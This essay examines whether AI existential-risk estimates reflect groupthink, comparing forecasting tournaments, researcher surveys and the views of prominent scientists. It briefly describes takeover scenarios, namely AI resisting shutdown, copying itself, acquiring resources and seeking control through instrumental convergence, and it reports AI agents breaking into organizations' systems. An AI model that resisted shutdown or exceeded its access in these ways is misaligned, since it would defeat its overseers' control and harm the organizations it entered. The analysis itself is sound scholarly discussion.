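The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which many people live comfortably under the control of machines would not count.

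| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
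| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics spent eight weeks on the community's arguments and barely changed their views, as we would expect if the community's estimates reflected groupthink. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that if a long, complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The commenter added that superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while safety researchers would have to give up the idea that their work might save the world.

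That is a good argument for the critics, but the organisers chose these skeptics because their estimates were low after months of discussion in the tournament, so they had already heard the arguments and not been persuaded. Outsiders chosen at random might have changed their estimates more.

The worried participants moved more in percentage points than the skeptics. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The worried participants' estimates responded to events, which counts against the charge of dogma, but debate with skeptics seems to have changed them little.

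The lack of movement is hard to read as evidence for or against groupthink, because both sides were stubborn. People may keep an estimate because it is sound and survives criticism, or because they refuse to listen. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's case well.

The two sides still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were of little use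 for prediction.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

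The skeptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. AI agents have since broken into other organizations' systems, which is part of what the skeptics had in mind. Asking the same eleven people again would be an easy way to find out whether such evidence changes their minds.

Participants on each side also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, so the skeptics' estimates depend on their peers too. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

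### Ignorance or selection?

Outsiders might be calmer because they haven't read the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

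Many of these experts didn't know the safety literature. Field asked them about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This is one of the central ideas in the case for existential risk, but 63% of them had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field reports that only 21% had heard of it, but his more detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

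The least worried participants also knew the least about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, the gap between the community and outsiders is poor evidence of groupthink, because the outsiders haven't considered the same arguments. But selection would produce the same pattern. Someone who finds a first essay on AI risk convincing will read more and pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds it silly will stop. Skeptics' unfamiliarity with the research therefore doesn't show that learning more would change their minds.

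The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The sample's ten or so safety researchers could explain part of the correlation, because they knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

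An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is little time to learn about an unfamiliar field.

A live event had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range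 to the 60–80% range after the event.

The first of those figures shows how strong self-selection can be. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even before Soares spoke, their estimates were far above those in broad surveys of AI researchers. The assumption that nobody would restrain the companies probably also raised their estimates.

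Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have already known the arguments, or they may have been better at spotting weak points, but ten people are too few to tell.

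Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't. This doesn't fit the idea that people are unworried because they don't know the arguments, though people who were both unworried and unfamiliar with the arguments probably didn't attend.

The event shows that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates without years of social pressure. It doesn't show that the arguments are right, since a skilled skeptic might have moved the same people just as far the other way. Some attendees may also have wanted to please the speaker, who co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether they still held their higher estimates a month later.

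### Different numbers, same premise

People can give very different numbers even if they have the same information, so the range from 5% to 95% at the summit doesn't prove that its attendees think independently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star, and three others might. If you count only the side you are sure of, the chance of rolling a star is one in six, or 17%. If you count every side that could have one, it is four in six, or 67%. Much of the disagreement about AI could be of this kind, because our uncertainty about the danger comes mostly from ignorance rather than known odds.

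Attendees agreed more closely about timing than about risk. The organisers asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a date later than 2045. This might be a sign of groupthink, since the summit attracts people who expect AGI soon. But in the tournament, people who expected slower progress were more often wrong, so the attendees may have agreed because they had followed AI progress closely.

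Members can also share a premise about the danger and still disagree widely about the total risk. Suppose two people both think that a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours would have a 90% chance of taking over. One thinks alignment has a 6% chance of failing, which puts the total risk at about 5%. The other thinks it has a 95% chance of failing, which puts the total at about 86%. If the shared figure should have been 9%, both estimates are ten times too high, and arguing about alignment would not reveal the error.

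The spread is therefore good evidence that the community doesn't enforce a single number, but it can't rule out a mistake that everyone shares. Survey organisers could look for such a mistake by asking members for the probability of each step in the argument, not just the final figure. If answers to one step were almost identical, that step would be the first place to look for groupthink and the one where a skeptic's opinion would be most useful.

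## Do researchers outside the safety community also give high estimates?

Alexander claims that experts with no ties to big AI companies are "just as concerned" as those who work for them, citing a large survey and two of the most famous computer scientists alive. These experts' concern is also evidence against groupthink if they developed it independently of the safety community.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

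For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind in early 2023. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, and came to suspect that their existing method was better. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, whereas a thousand copies of an AI model can each learn a different subject and share that knowledge almost at once, because they all store it in the same form. Hinton expects such systems to become more intelligent than people, and thinks they would probably seek control because control helps with almost any goal.

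Hinton's reasoning is only partly independent of the safety community's. His point about copies came from his own research, but his point about control is the community's idea of instrumental convergence.

Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but that has been true only since May 2023. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years, after it bought his start-up, and his former student Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI. Hinton gave up his job to speak freely, but at an age when many people have retired, so his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

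Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Hinton more often says 10% to 20%, which is one of the most widely quoted estimates, but in 2024 he explained that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He lowered the figure to take into account the opinions of people he knew who thought the risk was smaller.

If researchers adjust their published estimates out of respect for colleagues who disagree, averaging those estimates counts the colleagues' opinions twice. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 60%, but he says 20% in public for this reason, and a colleague's estimate is zero. A journalist who averages the 20% and the zero gets 10%, while the average of their own opinions is 30%.

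Yoshua Bengio, who founded an AI institute in Montreal, also changed his mind in 2023. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after a few months of ChatGPT he thought it would probably arrive within 5 to 20 years. He had come across the case for worrying in Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* but hadn't taken it seriously enough. He later suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that their work could do harm. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, which could include disasters short of extinction. He has since said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so his case for caution doesn't depend on the 20% estimate.

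Bengio never worked for a frontier lab and had little to do with the safety community before 2023, though he is much more involved now. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI, with money from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others. He became worried two years before that, so the funding can't explain why, though it might make it more awkward for him to change his mind.

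Russell is the least independent of the three. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, he asked what would happen if AI research succeeded, and by 2014 he was warning that a machine with the wrong objective could do enormous damage. Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million to the research centre he opened at Berkeley in 2016 to work on the problem. He also doesn't usually give a probability of his own, and instead argues that developers should have to show that the risk is tiny, as nuclear plant operators do. So he is a mainstream computer scientist who is worried about AI, but not an outsider with a high estimate.

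### LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. He had worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. But he has put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.01%, less than the risk from an asteroid. He argues that language models learn too little about the physical world to become superintelligent, and that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

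Alexander deals with LeCun in a parenthesis, saying he "runs a $3 billion AI company" and isn't worried. LeCun does have a commercial interest in reassuring people. From 2013 to 2025 he worked for Meta, which stood to lose from strict rules, and his new company is betting on an alternative to language models. But Alexander insists that running an AI company doesn't discredit Amodei's warnings, so he can't use LeCun's company to dismiss LeCun's reassurance. LeCun's view is also older than his company. He co-wrote an essay in 2019 telling people not to fear a machine takeover, though he already worked for Meta then.

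All three prize-winners know more about neural networks than almost anyone, but their estimates range from under 0.01% to over 50%, so knowing how to build these systems evidently isn't enough to determine how dangerous their successors will be.

### The worry before the community

Mathematicians were worried about intelligent machines long before a safety community existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control systems in animals and machines, warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In 1965 I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. He thought the first machine to surpass us would be the last invention we needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to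 control it.

Yudkowsky was born in 1979, so these men didn't get the idea from him. They weren't entirely independent of one another, because Good was Turing's assistant during the war. Their writing shows that people can come up with the worry without a community to encourage them. But none of them gave a probability, so we don't know whether they would have put the risk at 25%, the median at the 2026 summit.

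### What 2,778 researchers said

The best-known attempt to measure opinion across the AI field, rather than among a few celebrated scientists, comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 researchers replied to the October 2023 survey, about 15% of those invited.

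Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
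| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The two rows are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random and should have held similar views. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median, we shouldn't treat 5% as a precise measurement.

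Some researchers also gave answers much higher than the median. The mean answer to the question in the first row was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

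The surveys also offer a rough test of whether fear has spread from the labs to the rest of the field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hinton left Google, and the heads of three labs signed the statement on extinction. Over the same period, the mean chance researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times, as in 2016. If researchers had been adopting their leaders' fears, their estimates should have risen. AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023 and from two in 2022, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

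### People who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote. In the survey, "very little" meant that they didn't remember having thought about it, and "a little" meant that it had come up in conversation a few times.

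This is the most direct evidence against the groupthink claim, at least for estimates of around 5%. People who have barely discussed a subject haven't spent years absorbing a community's assumptions about it. Some may have seen headlines about extinction that spring, but the fall in estimates since 2022 suggests the headlines didn't frighten researchers much.

But the same people had hardly any basis for their answers. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question may say 5% because it sounds like a polite way of saying "unlikely, but who knows?" Their answers show that people can give estimates of this size without belonging to a close-knit community, but they are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

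They also leave a large gap unexplained. The typical attendee at the 2026 summit gave a figure five times as high, though for a slightly different question. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave somewhat higher figures than the rest, but this may only mean, as with Field's survey, that worried people study the subject more.

### Objections to the survey

Response rates were low, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey.

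Grace has several replies. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Even if everyone who quit or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. AI Impacts also found one bias that lowered the estimates, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher figures than other respondents when they did.

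These replies deal well with people who dropped out, but less well with those who never opened the email, whose views are unknown. Suppose 3,000 out of 20,000 researchers respond and half of them give 5% or more. If only one in five of the others would have said the same, the share for the whole field would be about a quarter. Response bias would then have made the headline figure wrong, because the true median would be below 5%, but the worry would not be a fringe view, because thousands of researchers would still take the danger seriously.

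Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. The complaint about that assumption is fair for the last row of the table, but the other three questions don't make it, and their results are no lower.

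Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Naming a mechanism might not have lowered the answers, since the version that mentioned loss of control got the highest ones. But his complaint suggests that respondents were imagining different things. Some wrote in other fears, and Grace accepts that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low.

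Asking for percentages may also encourage people to give answers that are too high. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These graduates then gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly. Those who have thought hard about AI risk have presumably made such comparisons already, and their estimates are slightly higher than average. She also points out that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That makes sense, but nobody seems to have tried the experiment on AI researchers, which would be easy to do.

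The people who ran the survey belong to the safety community, whose estimates are in question. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and Grace's paper acknowledges help from Tallinn and Kokotajlo. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce it. The safety community may well have influenced which questions the survey asked, but it didn't choose the respondents' answers, and AI Impacts has published the data so critics can check it.

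The respondents are not reliable forecasters. They put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same odds for every *job* until 2116, even though the two are nearly the same thing. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, and it has already solved several. These mistakes are a reason not to rely heavily on their extinction estimate, though they don't show that it is wrong.

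### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 more researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026. The title of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests growing alarm. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

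Neither figure is much higher than in 2023, when 70% wanted safety to get more priority and 51% of those asked about loss of control gave an estimate of at least 10%. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible after the events of 2026, but the survey can't show it.

The survey also doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as people in the labs. Ignoring differences in what each person was estimating, a researcher's answer of 10% is about the same as Hubinger's minimum but well below Amodei's 25%. The survey does support the weaker claim that a large share of researchers with no company to promote see a substantial danger.

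### Only 3% worry about it most

A team at University College London (UCL) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2024, it asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 completed surveys in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

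The two surveys are compatible because AI Impacts asked for a probability and UCL asked what worried researchers most. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and be almost certain that criminals will use AI to defraud elderly people. She could honestly tell AI Impacts 5%, which is the median answer, and tell UCL that fraud worries her most. O'Donovan and colleagues would then count her among the 97% who didn't choose existential risk. Even a researcher who puts extinction at 30% could tell UCL that he worries most about a few companies gaining too much power.

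Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median extinction estimate of 5%, but they worried more about deepfakes than about a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and the AI catastrophe came seventh.

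Still, the UCL result raises the question of how seriously researchers take their own estimates. A 5% chance that everyone dies seems far worse than the certainty of more deepfakes. Some researchers may think extinction is too distant to worry about, or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have given a number they don't believe, which would fit with how little they have thought about the risk.

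The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, gives the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Existential risk has 3.4%, but alignment and control fears are counted separately at 4.0%, as is disempowerment at 1.0%. AI Impacts' question would have covered disempowerment and some of the fears about control. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That is still a small minority, but not far behind malicious use, the most common worry. Existential risk alone also came up more than twice as often as energy use (1.4%) or environmental damage (1.3%), which critics often say it crowds out.

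O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They have a point, given how inconsistent the forecasts were. But asking for a single greatest worry also hides information, because a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible and one who ranks it second could give the same answer.

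The UCL survey probably has the larger problem with missing responses. The team invited 99,516 people and paid none of them. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed answers came from about 4% of those invited. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, has called existential claims a convenient smokescreen, so each survey comes from people with a known view of the subject. Both teams worded their questions in ways that suited their own interests, but that doesn't make either set of answers false.

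### Labs and universities

Neither survey found much evidence that researchers in industry are more worried than those in universities, though they should be if the labs' commercial interests produced the fear. AI Impacts reports medians of at least 5% in both groups, and Karanam says the share of people most worried about existential risk was about the same in both. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream. It could equally mean that people in different places found the same argument convincing.

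The comparison is of limited use because "industry" includes people who build software for banks, hospitals and carmakers. Someone who trains a fraud detector at a bank gains nothing when Anthropic looks powerful. Critics are accusing people who work at a few frontier labs, and no published survey seems to have asked a random sample of those people AI Impacts' question.

The employees' statement of July 2026 can't fill that gap, because it gives no probability and gave people no way to register disagreement. A lab could fill it by letting an outside group survey all its staff anonymously, with the same wording that AI Impacts uses for academics. If lab staff gave much higher figures than academics, the reason might still be that worried people choose to work at labs, especially Anthropic. But if they gave about 5%, critics would find it hard to argue that the labs are the source of the fear.

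### Support for slowing down

Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance may have changed more than their estimates of extinction risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. In the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

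The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so we can't read their results as a steady trend. The latest result suggests that unease about the pace of AI extends well beyond safety campaigners. It is weaker evidence that researchers fear extinction, because they might want a slowdown to protect jobs or to prevent more attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

It also came after weeks of news about Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so researchers may have been responding to what AI systems had done or to what famous people were saying about them. Asking them for their reasons would help separate the two. Any particular incident or experimental result they cited would be evidence we could check, but those who cited Hinton or Amodei would mostly be passing on an opinion we already had.
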